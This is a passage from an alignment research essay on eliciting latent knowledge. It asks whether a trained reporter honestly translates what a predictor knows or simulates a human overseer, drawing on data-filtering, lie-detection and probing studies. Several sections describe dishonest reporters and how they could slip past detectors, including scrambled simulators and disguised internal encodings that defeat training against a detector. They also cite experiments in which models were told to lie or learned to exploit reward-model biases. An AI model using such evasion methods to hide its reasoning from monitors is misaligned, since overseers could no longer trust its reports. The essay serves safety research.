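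Human-made objects and the training questions would still reveal how people think. *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* also raises the more general worry that concealment relies on keeping a fixed set of facts from a learner that keeps getting better at inferring them. Cryptographers call this security through obscurity, and they prefer systems that stay safe even when an attacker knows everything about the design except a secret key. Christiano compares AI assistants in the labeling process to the key, because developers can add more of them as the model improves. He thinks moderate leaks about people might be harmless, but he would return to concealment only if other approaches failed.

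A more limited measure is to hide the labels from the predictor. Christiano and colleagues recommend training some reporters on data that the predictor has never seen, so that its predictions of what the human evaluators can detect are uncertain. If the predictor has already computed a prediction of the labeler's answer, this could make that prediction less accurate, and so less useful to a reporter that just copies it. However, the reporter is still trained on the labels and can learn from them what the evaluators notice.

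Other entrants suggested deleting random parts of the input, so that a simulator would have to guess whether the overseer had seen a clue in the missing part. The Alignment Research Center replies that the simulator can still give its best guess, using the fact that the overseer was confident enough to include the question in the training set. Incomplete input makes inference harder for any predictor that works with it, not just for a simulator.

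### What data filtering can remove

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested how well removing text about a subject before training keeps a language model ignorant of it. The study filtered material related to biological threats out of the models' training data. Filtering can produce safeguards that are hard to undo, but the most tamper-resistant version combined it with two other safeguards. Filtering in stages generally did less damage to the models' general knowledge but removed slightly less of the unwanted knowledge.

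Choosing what to remove from training data is difficult even for a well-defined subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes experiments that aimed to remove medical ability while preserving related knowledge of biology. The results suggest that models can learn a subject from short passages in documents about something else. Deleting every document that contains such a passage would discard a lot of harmless text, so the researchers filtered individual tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads).

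Knowledge of people is spread much more widely through training text than knowledge of medicine. A news story, a recipe or a complaint about a train reveals what its writer noticed and took for granted. A language model is also trained to predict what people will write next, which it would do badly without any knowledge of human beliefs. Developers could more plausibly remove facts about particular labelers or the training process. But in the vault example, the overseer goes wrong by trusting a clear picture, and a simulator can predict that without any facts about who the overseer is.

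Later training can also teach a model what filtering kept out. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained language models on text without medical material, interleaved with steps that made the models worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text a model had to be trained on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. For models with a billion parameters, the extra steps raised this amount more than twentyfold compared with filtering alone.

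In these experiments, someone who tampers with the model supplies the missing material. A reporter's ordinary training also supplies it, because every label is an example of what the overseer believes. If suppression made a simulator need twenty times as many labels, developers might be able to stop training before the reporter learned to imitate people. That would help only if a translator needed fewer labels than the simulator, and the medical experiments provide no evidence about that.

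*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar dependence on the later training data. The researchers withheld viral proteins from a model with 3 billion parameters, then trained it further on laboratory measurements of viral and other proteins. It still ranked new viral measurements less accurately than an unfiltered model, scoring 0.063 lower on a correlation scale where a perfect ranking scores 1. When they trained it on the withheld proteins before the measurements, no measurable gap remained. These studies provide only indirect evidence, because none tried to remove knowledge of people. They suggest that filtering can make a specialized subject harder to relearn, but give little reason to think that a model trained on human text could stay ignorant of what people believe.

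### Looking for a model of people inside the reporter

Developers could also let the predictor contain information about people and penalize a reporter that uses it. Calvin McCarter's "mind-blindness" proposal, which earned an honorable mention in the prize competition, uses two extra models. One is a human simulator, which developers deliberately train to predict how a person would answer questions about their beliefs. The other is a detector, whose task is to predict the simulator's activations from the reporter's. Developers reward the reporter for answering correctly and for making the detector fail.

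The detector examines the reporter's internal state because a dishonest reporter could easily pretend to be bad at predicting people. McCarter argues that hiding every trace of a simulation would be harder. He had not fully analyzed whether the proposal survives the known counterexamples.

The penalty could also fall on an honest reporter. The overseer's beliefs are true on the training questions, so a translator's internal answer of "the diamond is there" helps to predict what a simulator computes. The Alignment Research Center notes that proposals of this kind need a way to measure predicting people separately from reporting well. The detector could try to predict what people say when they are unsure, or how unsure they think they are.

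Other entrants proposed measuring how much they had to change a reporter before it made good predictions about people, or looking for structural similarities between the reporter and a known model of human behavior. The scrambled simulator that defeats the repaired specificity penalty also defeats all of these tests, because nobody can usefully adapt it to other predictions about people. When a detector finds nothing, developers therefore still don't know whether the reporter is a translator or a scrambled simulator.

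The simulator may be faster than the translator even with the extra running time. In the earlier example of a large predictor and easy questions, translation takes 10^11 steps and simulation takes 10^6. A scrambled simulator could take 10,000 times as long as a plain one and still be ten times faster than the translator.

Much weaker disguises may work against a particular detector. A reporter could, for example, store the overseer's belief as 1 for "safe" and 0 for "gone", but flip the digit whenever some unrelated random digit is 1. The stored digit alone would then give no information about the belief, but a detector could recover the belief by combining the two digits. Training against a detector rewards disguises that the detector fails to detect, so developers have more reason to worry about disguises under this training than under a penalty on length alone.

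*Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* prompted a related suggestion to train a model so that an adversary can't extract a particular fact from its internal state. Christiano replied that this works best when the fact is a random number that the adversary has no other way to learn. Facts about people don't vary between training runs, so the adversary can learn them independently, and its success then doesn't show that the model's internal state contains them. But if developers give the adversary too little time or computing power to learn about people, the model may be able to hide what it knows.

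### Starting while translation is cheap

A final group of prize winners accepted that simulating the overseer may be easier than reporting what the AI knows when the predictor is large, and tried to keep the reporter from switching to simulation. Derek Shiller, Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, and Oam Patel proposed training a series of gradually more complex predictors, each with its own reporter. They would penalize the change from one reporter to the next instead of the whole reporter.

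Suppose that a simulator takes 105,000 bits, as in the earlier example, and that the first translator takes 50,000. Each new predictor then adds 20,000 bits to the translator. After ten steps the translator takes 250,000 bits, and an ordinary length penalty would favor the simulator. Under the new penalty, each update to the translator counts as 20,000 bits and switching to a simulator counts as about 105,000, so the reporter stays honest. The Alignment Research Center compares this to a common view among machine-learning researchers, that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because staying honest takes only small updates.

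The reasoning fails if a predictor acquires a new way of predicting that has no intermediate stages. In the Game of Life, a predictor might start with moving objects and later begin to track cells. It could phase in the cells by averaging the two forecasts, with very little weight on the new one at first. But a translator needs a complete set of definitions for the cells before it can translate anything they represent. If those definitions take 150,000 bits, adding a simulator for that part of the predictor takes fewer bits. The result is a reporter that translates what the predictor represents as objects and imitates people's answers about the rest.

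A predictor might also learn to convert between objects and cells to help its own predictions, for example to examine one important region in more detail. The reporter could then reuse that conversion to answer honestly with little added complexity. The Alignment Research Center doubts that this can be relied on. In the cases it worries about, translation is more complex than predicting with either objects or cells, so the predictor may improve more by using the same bits to forecast better from cells, until it no longer needs the objects.

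## Does the mental effort of lying in humans tell us anything about AI?

People usually take longer to lie than to tell the truth, and many psychologists attribute the delay to extra mental work. If a dishonest model had to do the same extra work, honest reporting might take less computation. The analogy is appealing because a liar has to keep track of what the listener believes, and a human simulator also has to work out what someone believes.

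### Why lying takes effort

As Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues (2017) explain in *Lying Takes Time*, people who tell the truth only have to remember it, while liars also have to keep it in mind without letting it slip out, make up something else that fits what the listener already knows, and monitor themselves and the listener for signs that the lie is failing. The most detailed theory of this kind divides lying into four stages, each of which can add effort: recalling the truth, deciding whether and how to alter it, constructing the lie, and delivering it.

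The theory implies that the truth comes to mind first, and some experiments support this. In one, people answered by moving a Nintendo Wii remote towards one of the possible answers. When they lied, their arms tended to start towards the truthful answer before turning to the false one.

### How large the delay is

Suchotzki and colleagues combined the results of 114 experiments with a total of 3,307 participants. In each experiment, a computer timed the same people giving true and false answers, with at least 20 trials of each kind. In the Sheffield Lie Test, a common design, the color of each question determines how participants should answer, for instance truthfully if yellow and falsely if blue.

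Lies took 115 milliseconds longer on average in the 90 experiments for which the researchers had average times. To compare all 114 experiments, they divided the average delay by the amount it varies from person to person, which gave 1.26. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 1.05, which is still large. If the delays follow a bell curve, about 85% of people are slower when they lie. None of the experiments found that truthful answers took significantly longer.

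The delay is much harder to detect in conversation. Two earlier meta-analyses of behavior in interviews estimated it at 0.02 and 0.13, and *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* cites another, of 41 studies, that estimated it at 0.18. Suchotzki and colleagues attribute the small effects to imprecise timing, often with a stopwatch, and too few answers per person. They accept that their result may not apply to face-to-face interviews. Even on a computer, people can hide the delay, for example by slowing their truthful answers. In 17 studies where participants were told how to beat the test, the average effect was only 0.13 and was not statistically significant.

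### Adding a second task

If lying uses up mental capacity, a second task should make it harder to lie well, so some researchers recommend giving people extra work during an interview. Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017) combined studies of this technique and two others, encouraging people to say more and asking them unexpected questions. They found that these techniques identified 67% of lies and 67% of truths, compared with 47% and 57% for a standard approach. Overall accuracy was 71%, compared with 56%. Since 71% is higher than the accuracy for either lies or truths, these averages can't all come from the same studies weighted in the same way.

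In *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach*, Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018) reanalyzed the evidence. They argued that the apparent support for the approach was inflated because Vrij and colleagues had confused different outcome measures, benefited from control groups with abnormal results, and used unreliable data.

Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues (2018) tested how extra mental load affects reaction times in *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?*, a meta-analysis of 21 studies with 792 participants. Eleven of the studies were unpublished, which reduces the risk that journals had filtered out negative results. In some studies, participants had to remember a string of letters while they answered. In others, they had gone without sleep or answered in a foreign language.

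| Condition | Truthful answers | Lies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra load | 1,019 ms | 1,205 ms | 186 ms |
| Extra load | 1,054 ms | 1,201 ms | 147 ms |

The load slowed truthful answers by 35 milliseconds and barely changed the time taken to lie, so the difference between them shrank. Load significantly reduced the difference in eight of the studies and significantly increased it in only two. Verschuere and colleagues suggest that load interferes with retrieving the true answer. Telling the truth therefore takes some effort too, just as a direct translator has to find the relevant facts in the predictor before reporting them.

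### When lying becomes easier

The delay also depends on what people are used to doing. In *When deception becomes easy*, participants took 1,577 milliseconds to lie and 1,410 to tell the truth, but the difference depended on how often they had to lie. Other evidence on practice and preparation is less clear. Vendemia, Buzan and Simon-Dack (2005) found in *Reaction Time of Motor Responses in Two-Stimulus Paradigms Involving Deception and Congruity* that the delay was the same however prepared people were to deceive. Suchotzki and colleagues found no sign that it changed with the number of trials in an experiment.

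Some of the mental effort of lying comes from choosing a lie. Williams, Bott and colleagues (2013), in *Telling Lies*, showed people a colored square and had them either name its color or claim it was a different color. Lying added less delay when people chose whether to lie than when the researchers told them to. In further experiments, it added more delay when people had two or three possible lies instead of one.

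*Memory‐Based Deception Detection* points out that the 114 experiments lack self-initiated lying, a key part of deception in real life. Some studies find that people who can earn money by lying do so more often when they are tired or in a hurry, which suggests that dishonesty can be the automatic response. But other studies, cited by Köbis and colleagues (2019), find that people lie less for their own profit during a demanding memory task and send fewer deceptive messages under time pressure.

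Suchotzki and colleagues suggest that such studies measure the decision to lie, whereas reaction-time experiments measure the effort of telling the lie. A person might decide to lie quickly and still take longer to produce the lie than to tell the truth.

### A liar and a human simulator do different work

According to the cognitive theory, a liar does everything a truth-teller does and then does more:

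liar's effort = recalling the truth + suppressing it + choosing a false answer + monitoring the listener

The total is greater than the effort of recalling the truth alone, which is all that a truth-teller needs. A human simulator has a different cost:

simulator's effort = working out what the overseer believes

The simulator doesn't have to look up the truth, so it has nothing to suppress, and it can take more or less computation than the translator.

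A human simulator is more like someone who sincerely reports another person's opinion. If a student asks a historian what medieval astronomers thought the Sun moved around, the historian says "the Earth". A historian who knows modern astronomy might have to hold back the modern answer, but one who had never learned it would not. The reporter can be like the second historian even though the predictor contains the truth, because it can answer without reading that part of the predictor.

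A penalty on circuit size already rules out the reporter that most resembles a liar, which computes both the truth and the overseer's belief, then selects one to report. The human evidence is consistent with this, but it doesn't help us compare the translator with the simulator.

Liars and simulators both have to work out what someone else believes, but the reaction-time experiments measure very little of that work. In the Sheffield Lie Test, the color of the question tells people when to lie, the false answer is usually just the opposite of the true one, and people don't have to make up a story that will convince a listener. The 115-millisecond delay therefore probably comes mostly from conflict with the truth, and a simulator can avoid that conflict.

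Truthful answers may also come quickly to people partly out of habit. A reporter's habitual answer is whichever one its training reinforced. If it learned to predict the overseer's beliefs from the start, it would have no habit of honesty to overcome.

### Lying within a fixed amount of computation

A person can take an extra tenth of a second to answer when lying, but a language model that answers immediately with one token does about the same amount of computation whether the answer is true or false. Any extra effort has to appear in how the model uses that computation or in how many tokens it writes before it answers.

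In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this effort inside models. They mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, and told it to lie about simple facts such as the capital of Australia. At each layer, they decoded the word that the model's internal state was closest to predicting. False answers such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" appeared while the model was still processing the formatting tokens between the question and its reply.

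When the researchers then switched off parts of the early and middle layers at those tokens, the model became worse at lying and often told the truth instead. They didn't find the same dependence on the formatting tokens when the model answered truthfully. Lying also relied on very few of the model's attention heads. Switching off 12 of the 1,024 heads reduced false answers to about the rate at which the model made honest mistakes.

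This resembles the human theory in that the lie depends on an extra step, and the truth often comes out when that step is removed. But the model processes the formatting tokens whether it lies or not, so the extra step adds no computation and doesn't slow the answer. The experiment also tested instructed lying, in which the model has to read and follow a request for a false answer. It didn't test whether a model can predict what a mistaken overseer believes without using the truth.

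### Reasoning length when models give false answers

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they can use more computation on some answers than on others. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) used the number of tokens in these steps as a counterpart to human reaction time. They gave three models 210 multiple-choice questions, each with one correct answer out of four. The models had to play a truth-teller, a liar, or someone who answers without caring what is true. The researchers repeated the questions many times and discarded answers that contradicted the truth-teller's or liar's role.

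The table shows how many reasoning tokens the models used in the two untruthful roles, as a multiple of the number they used as truth-tellers. Gemma's figures exclude answers it gave without reasoning.

| Model | Liar | Indifferent to truth | Correct answers when indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-e4b | 1.11 | 1.10 | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.04 | 2.07 | 76.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-9b | 3.13 | 4.05 | 41.2% |

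Gemma also skipped reasoning on 28% of questions as a truth-teller but only 6% as a liar, so its overall difference is larger than the table shows. But when it did reason, it used about as many tokens for truths as for lies on questions about facts and common opinions.

Some of the models' reasoning resembles what psychologists describe in people. The models sometimes identified the correct answer, ruled it out, and then reasoned about which wrong answer to give. Choosing between three wrong answers may have added to the effort, as it did in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. A yes-or-no question would remove that choice, so it might produce a smaller difference.

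The indifferent role comes closer to a human simulator, because neither has to consult the truth. Morales and colleagues expected it to take the fewest tokens for this reason, but it took about as many as lying, or more. This is weak evidence that simulation takes a lot of computation, because the models didn't ignore the truth as intended. Choosing at random would have given 25% correct answers, but all three models scored well above or below that.

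GPT-OSS answered three quarters of the questions correctly when it was supposed to be indifferent, but it still used twice as many tokens as when it was told to be truthful. Producing falsehoods therefore can't account for all the extra tokens. Morales and colleagues found that models sometimes reasoned about what their role required, or about whether the instruction was a test of their safety training. A reporter trained on an overseer's answers has no such role to interpret, so it wouldn't need the tokens used for this reasoning.

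### More reasoning can also produce more honesty

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) studied the decision to deceive by giving models dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something. In one, a manager praises someone for a colleague's analysis, and that person would lose a raise by correcting the mistake. The model had to recommend either the honest or the dishonest option.

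Models that answered immediately favored honesty about 80% of the time. They were more likely to choose it if they reasoned first, and in most of the models longer reasoning increased honesty further. Reasoning also made Gemini 3 Flash more honest, but the amount of reasoning made little difference. The researchers contrast this with evidence that people become less honest when they have time to deliberate.

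They also found that dishonest recommendations were less stable. Rewording the dilemma, asking for another answer, or adding random noise to the model's internal state reversed dishonest choices more often than honest ones. They then checked which option the model favored after each sentence of its reasoning. When reasoning changed the initial choice, models that ended up honest settled on their final answer sooner than those that ended up dishonest.

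These models were less honest when they answered immediately, which takes the least computation. This result is therefore not evidence that honesty takes less computation than deception, and a penalty on reasoning length could make the models recommend deception more often. The experiment also measures which option a model prefers, which is closer to a person's decision to lie than to the effort of stating a falsehood. Neither option requires the model to predict what a mistaken overseer would say.

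A more relevant experiment would describe a scene in which tampering fools an observer. In some trials, researchers could ask the model what really happened, and in others, what the observer would conclude, then compare the number of reasoning tokens. Neither question would require the model to play a liar or suppress an answer it had been asked for. The researchers could also independently vary the complexity of the tampering and of the observer's reasoning. If the earlier analysis of computation is right, predicting the observer's belief should take fewer tokens than reporting what happened when the tampering is complicated but the observer's reasoning is simple.

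## How cheaply can truth and predicted belief be decoded from activations?

Reasoning tokens show only the work that a model writes out. To find out what else it has worked out, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads one property from the model's activations (the numbers its layers pass along as it processes text). A probe is a very simple reporter. If one probe can read whether the diamond is there and another can read what the overseer believes, the resources each probe needs can be used to roughly compare a direct translator with a human simulator that reuses the predictor's model of people.

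### Measuring the cost of reading something

Probe size is the simplest measure of how hard information is to decode. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant, so it needs 4,097 parameters to read a layer with 4,096 activations. Researchers can also count the labeled examples a probe needs, or find the earliest layer where it works, which shows how much of the model has to run first.

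Accuracy is a poor measure of how easily information can be decoded from activations, because a large probe can learn a task by itself. Voita and Titov (2020) showed this in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* using ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, and also to predict tags assigned to words at random. ELMo can't have encoded the random tags, but the probe on its lowest layer still got 96.3% of them right, compared with 93.7% of the parts of speech.

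They proposed measuring *codelength* instead. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The codelength is the number of bits the sender has to transmit for the receiver to recover the labels. If both have the same probe and it gives the correct label probability p, that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and about 0.15 bits at 90%. The receiver doesn't start with a trained probe, though, so the codelength also has to include the bits needed to convey the probe.

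The *online code* does this by sending the labels in blocks. The sender transmits the first block without a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and repeat. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the total is

codelength = t₁ · log₂ K − Σ over i of log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the labels in the next one. A probe that learns from few examples gets a short code. The alternative, the *variational code*, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. Voita and Titov found that the two methods agreed. On ELMo's lowest layer, the real tags took 163,000 bits under the variational code and the random ones 267,000, although the probe was more accurate on the random ones.

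The following invented example has 1,000 yes-or-no labels, half of them "yes". Both probes end up 95% accurate.

| Labels sent | Bits for predicted belief | Bits for truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 50 | 50 |
| 51–100 | 20 | 40 |
| 101–200 | 30 | 60 |
| 201–1,000 | 100 | 150 |
| Total | 200 | 300 |

Suppose that each fully trained probe assigns probability 1 to the correct label in 900 cases and 1/2 in the other 100. Encoding all the labels with it then takes 100 bits. Voita and Titov attribute the rest of the online codelength to the probe itself, which is 100 bits for belief and 200 for truth. If these were the lengths of the shortest possible readouts, a prior based on program length would make the belief readout 2^100 times as probable as the truth readout.

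The labels in such a test have to be balanced. If 95% of them were "yes", a sender could encode them in about 286 bits per 1,000 labels without looking at the activations. Truth and belief also have to differ in many cases, since identical labels have identical codelengths.

Codelength is still in use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the same two ways of computing it. According to *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), the online version is particularly suited to fine-tuned networks, where it is unclear how parameter count relates to real complexity. The result depends on the learning algorithm, though. Studies of truth and belief usually report accuracy instead of codelength, so readers have to judge how hard decoding was from the probe, the layer and the labels.

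### Truth in models trained to make mistakes

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built the "quirky" models that answer accurately for Alice and wrongly for Bob to test whether probes can find the truth when a model's output is false. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, they fine-tuned eight models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on 12 tasks each. Bob's mistakes follow rules. In the addition task, for example, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

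Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on prompts that mentioned Alice. The model's output is correct on those prompts, so a probe could fit the labels by tracking either the truth or the model's upcoming output. The labels can't distinguish the two, just as they can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. They then applied the probes to Bob's prompts, where the truth and the output differ.

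Probes on the middle layers usually still tracked the truth, while some on later layers tracked the model's wrong output instead. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. In a harder test, probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe scored 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. For comparison, a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels scored 0.53, and one trained on Alice's correct labels and tested on her own hard questions scored 0.87. The best probe therefore recovered about three quarters of the gap between those two scores.

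These results depend on choosing a good layer without looking at Bob's prompts. Mallen and colleagues took the earliest layer that reached at least 95% of the best layer's margin over chance. If the best layer scored 0.90, which is 0.40 above chance, they would pick the first layer that scored at least 0.88.

Most of the fine-tuning made only a small adjustment to a model that had already learned from ordinary text. When the researchers retrained all the weights instead, the best method still recovered 69% of the gap, compared with 76% for the same models after the small adjustment. This suggests that the truth was not easy to find merely because the models had learned it first and Bob's errors only superficially. Varied wording had a larger effect. On Mistral 7B, the average across all methods fell from 63% to 41% when the prompts came in many styles, and rose back to 61% when each of those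 prompts ended by asking whether the statement was correct.

### Errors that appear in later layers

Models can also copy errors from their prompts. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (*Overthinking the Truth*, 2023) gave 11 language models classification tasks whose worked examples had wrong labels. They read the models' intermediate predictions with the *logit lens*, which applies a model's output step to an earlier layer and so needs no trained probe.

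In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, right and wrong examples led to similar accuracy up to about layer 13. After that, accuracy rose with right examples and fell with wrong ones. With wrong examples, the full model was correct 37.4% of the time, and switching off everything after layer 16 raised this to 47.7%. Switching off only the attention heads in those layers worked almost as well. Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to heads that attend to earlier examples and copy their false labels.

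Here the more accurate answer took less computation, as it must for a penalty on late layers to work. The advantage is limited, though. GPT-J was correct 65.5% of the time with correct examples, so stopping early recovered only about a third of the accuracy lost to incorrect ones. In the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, stopping early gained less than one percentage point. The models were also copying a pattern of labels in their prompt, which takes much less work than inferring what a mistaken person would conclude from a video.

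More recent work suggests that the layer at which truth can be decoded depends on the kind of statement. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), signs of factual truth appear early but separate from other features, such as whether a sentence is negated, only in the middle layers. Signs of arithmetic truth continue to emerge through the late layers. A penalty on late layers would therefore hurt honest answers about arithmetic more than those about facts.

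The layer where a probe works best may come after the layer where the model computed the information, because later layers carry forward what earlier ones have added. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) therefore looks for the layer where the probe's score rises most steeply. A study that tests only one late layer can overestimate how much computation a fact needs.

### What a character believes

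To compare truth with belief directly, researchers need cases where someone is wrong. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses short stories. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. Each story is followed by a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and probes must decode whether it is true and whether Noor believes it. Across both versions, a statement's truth doesn't help predict whether she believes it.

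They trained a linear probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads of Mistral 7B. Each head outputs 128 numbers, so each probe has 129 parameters. Probes on many heads, spread over all but the first layers, decoded the truth accurately. Most probes for Noor's belief did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

Truth was therefore easier to locate, although both kinds of probe were the same size. This advantage may amount to only a few bits. In a hypothetical case where half of the 1,024 heads carry the truth, picking out one of them takes 1 bit. If only eight carry the belief, picking out one of those takes log₂(1,024/8), or 7 bits. This 6-bit difference is much smaller than the number of bits needed to specify a probe's weights, so a belief probe could make up for it if its weights needed slightly less precision.

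Mistral was also bad at identifying false beliefs. When Zhu and colleagues asked it directly what a character believed, it was right 95% of the time if the character had seen the change but only 33% if the character hadn't. GPT-4 scored 99% and 98%, respectively. Belief may have been hard to decode from Mistral's activations because the model rarely computed it. Still, the representations that the probes found did affect its answers. Pushing the activations in a direction that separates the character's belief from the truth raised Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs to 66% but lowered its accuracy on true ones to 85%.

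Belief may be easier to find in other models. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) studied models that process images as well as text and found that many attention heads accurately captured the main character's belief. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that representations of belief become more reliable as models get larger and after they are trained to follow instructions. But these representations also change with the wording of a prompt, even where the wording shouldn't matter, whereas representations of the truth are fairly stable. A belief probe might then need more labels to cover the different wordings, which would lengthen its code.

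### What probes find without labels

If people can't label the truth, a probe might look for it by its logical properties. *Contrast-consistent search* uses pairs of texts that are identical except that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". With p⁺ and p⁻ for the probabilities the probe assigns to them, it minimizes

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term makes the probabilities add up to one, and the second penalizes a probe for assigning 50% to everything. Both are zero if the probe assigns 1 to the true answer and 0 to the false one.

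Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss terms can also be zero for a probe that tracks any other yes-or-no feature of the questions. They added "banana" to the end of half their prompts and "shed" to the rest. A probe that outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for banana, and the reverse for shed, has zero loss. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, many of the probes learned this rule and classified movie reviews no better than chance.

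Next they added a person's opinion. Each prompt described Alice as an expert on reviews and stated, at random, that she thought the review was positive or negative. Contrast-consistent probes on layer 30 of 80 predicted her opinion and failed to classify the reviews. Two other methods that use no labels, based on the main clusters or the main direction of variation in the activations, did the same. In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice as always giving the wrong topic for texts about companies, but didn't state her answer to the final question. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted her wrong answer, while the other two methods mostly stayed accurate.

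These experiments come closest to showing that predicted belief is easier to find than truth, though Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may not be detecting a belief at all. When the prompt includes Alice's opinion, a probe could succeed by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice. An ordinary linear probe also decoded truth well in all their experiments, but it had to be trained on correct labels.

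Mallen and colleagues had more success with unlabeled methods, which rarely switched to the model's wrong output. These methods recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when trained on Alice's easy ones. Contrast-consistent search recovered only 15% when trained on all the data, the setting these methods were designed for. Easy questions probably make truth more prominent because the model gets more of them right.

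The same weakness shows up in newer models. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the correct solution to a math problem from two options, and the prompt included a character agreeing with one of them, chosen at random. This interfered with the unsupervised methods more than extra punctuation or a change of tense did. On comments by politicians and others, most methods detected political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual correctness. A probe trained on labeled comparisons of numbers was not reliable either.

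### Readers that do more work

Some information is easy to decode only with a probe that reads the right parts of the text. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tested whether probes could predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, to multiple-choice questions from its activations as it reasoned. A linear probe was right 31.85% of the time, only slightly better than chance. An *attention probe*, which can combine activations from many points in the text, was right 87.98% of the time. Attention probes failed when trained on random labels, so the probe was not just learning the task by itself. The model seems to update its answer at particular tokens instead of storing it at every one, which resembles the predictor that keeps its sentence about the diamond in an unpredictable place.

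Probes are also less accurate when statements are harder to check. In *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), a linear probe detected statements that a source text didn't support. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.97 and 0.99 on two sets of news stories, but 0.75 on a dataset where most contradictions were logical and harder to spot from the wording. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probes could do no better than chance when checking a statement required counting more than two items in a list, even when the items were familiar facts.

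Researchers have also used language models as readers. *CoSToM* (2026) copies an activation from one run of a model into a second copy of the model, then asks the second copy what a character believes. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a persona inside the model to report what it knows, and contrasts this with methods that train a separate decoder to interpret activations. Both are much closer to the reporters that Christiano and colleagues imagined, because they can answer questions in words. But a reader with billions of parameters can do a lot of reasoning itself, including about what people would believe. Its success therefore shows much less about how easily a fact can be read from activations than the success of a probe with 129 parameters does.

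### What a model is ready to put into words

Both truth and belief would be especially cheap to report if the model already held them in a form it could state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, looks for such content with the *Jacobian lens*. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change to an activation affects the model's final layer, at the same point in the text and at every later one. They averaged the effects over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J. For an activation h, the lens computes

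softmax(W · norm(J · h))

where W is the model's own output matrix, "norm" rescales the numbers and softmax turns them into scores that add up to one. The words with the highest scores are those that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. The logit lens leaves out J, and so gives unreadable results in many earlier layers.

The matrix is large, but computing it requires no labels. A short program could recompute it from the model and a collection of prompts, so it would add few bits to a reporter's description, though running the program takes a lot of computation. On Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in code it was reading and identified suspicious search results as an attempt to manipulate it. The lens gave mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers and mainly showed the next word in the last few.

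Most of the model's features lie outside the part the lens can read. When the researchers suppressed the readable part, the model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it did worse at more complex reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to the difference between a plan people can describe and the adjustments they make without noticing to stay upright. If a model needs the readable part for complex reasoning, it may be easier for the model to report a theft it worked out in several steps than one it detected without such reasoning.

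However, the lens does not favor truth over belief. In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models (which score answers during training), it surfaced the words "reward" and "bias", so thoughts about an evaluator can be as ready for use as thoughts about the world. The lens also doesn't show how the words it lists are related, so "diamond" and "gone" could appear either because the model has detected a theft or because it expects the overseer to suspect one. Researchers describe the lens as approximate and incomplete, and unless they extend it, it reads only concepts that fit in a single token.

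A model's activations may encode a word that the model never outputs. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without stating it. They recovered the word using the logit lens and related tools, and also using only the model's text. This was an easy case because the secret was a single word that the model needed for every description.

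### The results side by side

The scores in the table use different scales, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Source | Model | Reader | Layer | Truth | Belief, opinion or copied error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues | Eight models, up to 12B | Linear probe, trained on easy questions | Earliest informative layer | 75% of the gap recovered on hard questions | Some late-layer probes follow the wrong output |
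| Halawi and colleagues | GPT-J 6B | The model's own output step | 16, or the last | 47.7% correct at layer 16 | Accuracy falls to 37.4% at the last layer as the model copies errors |
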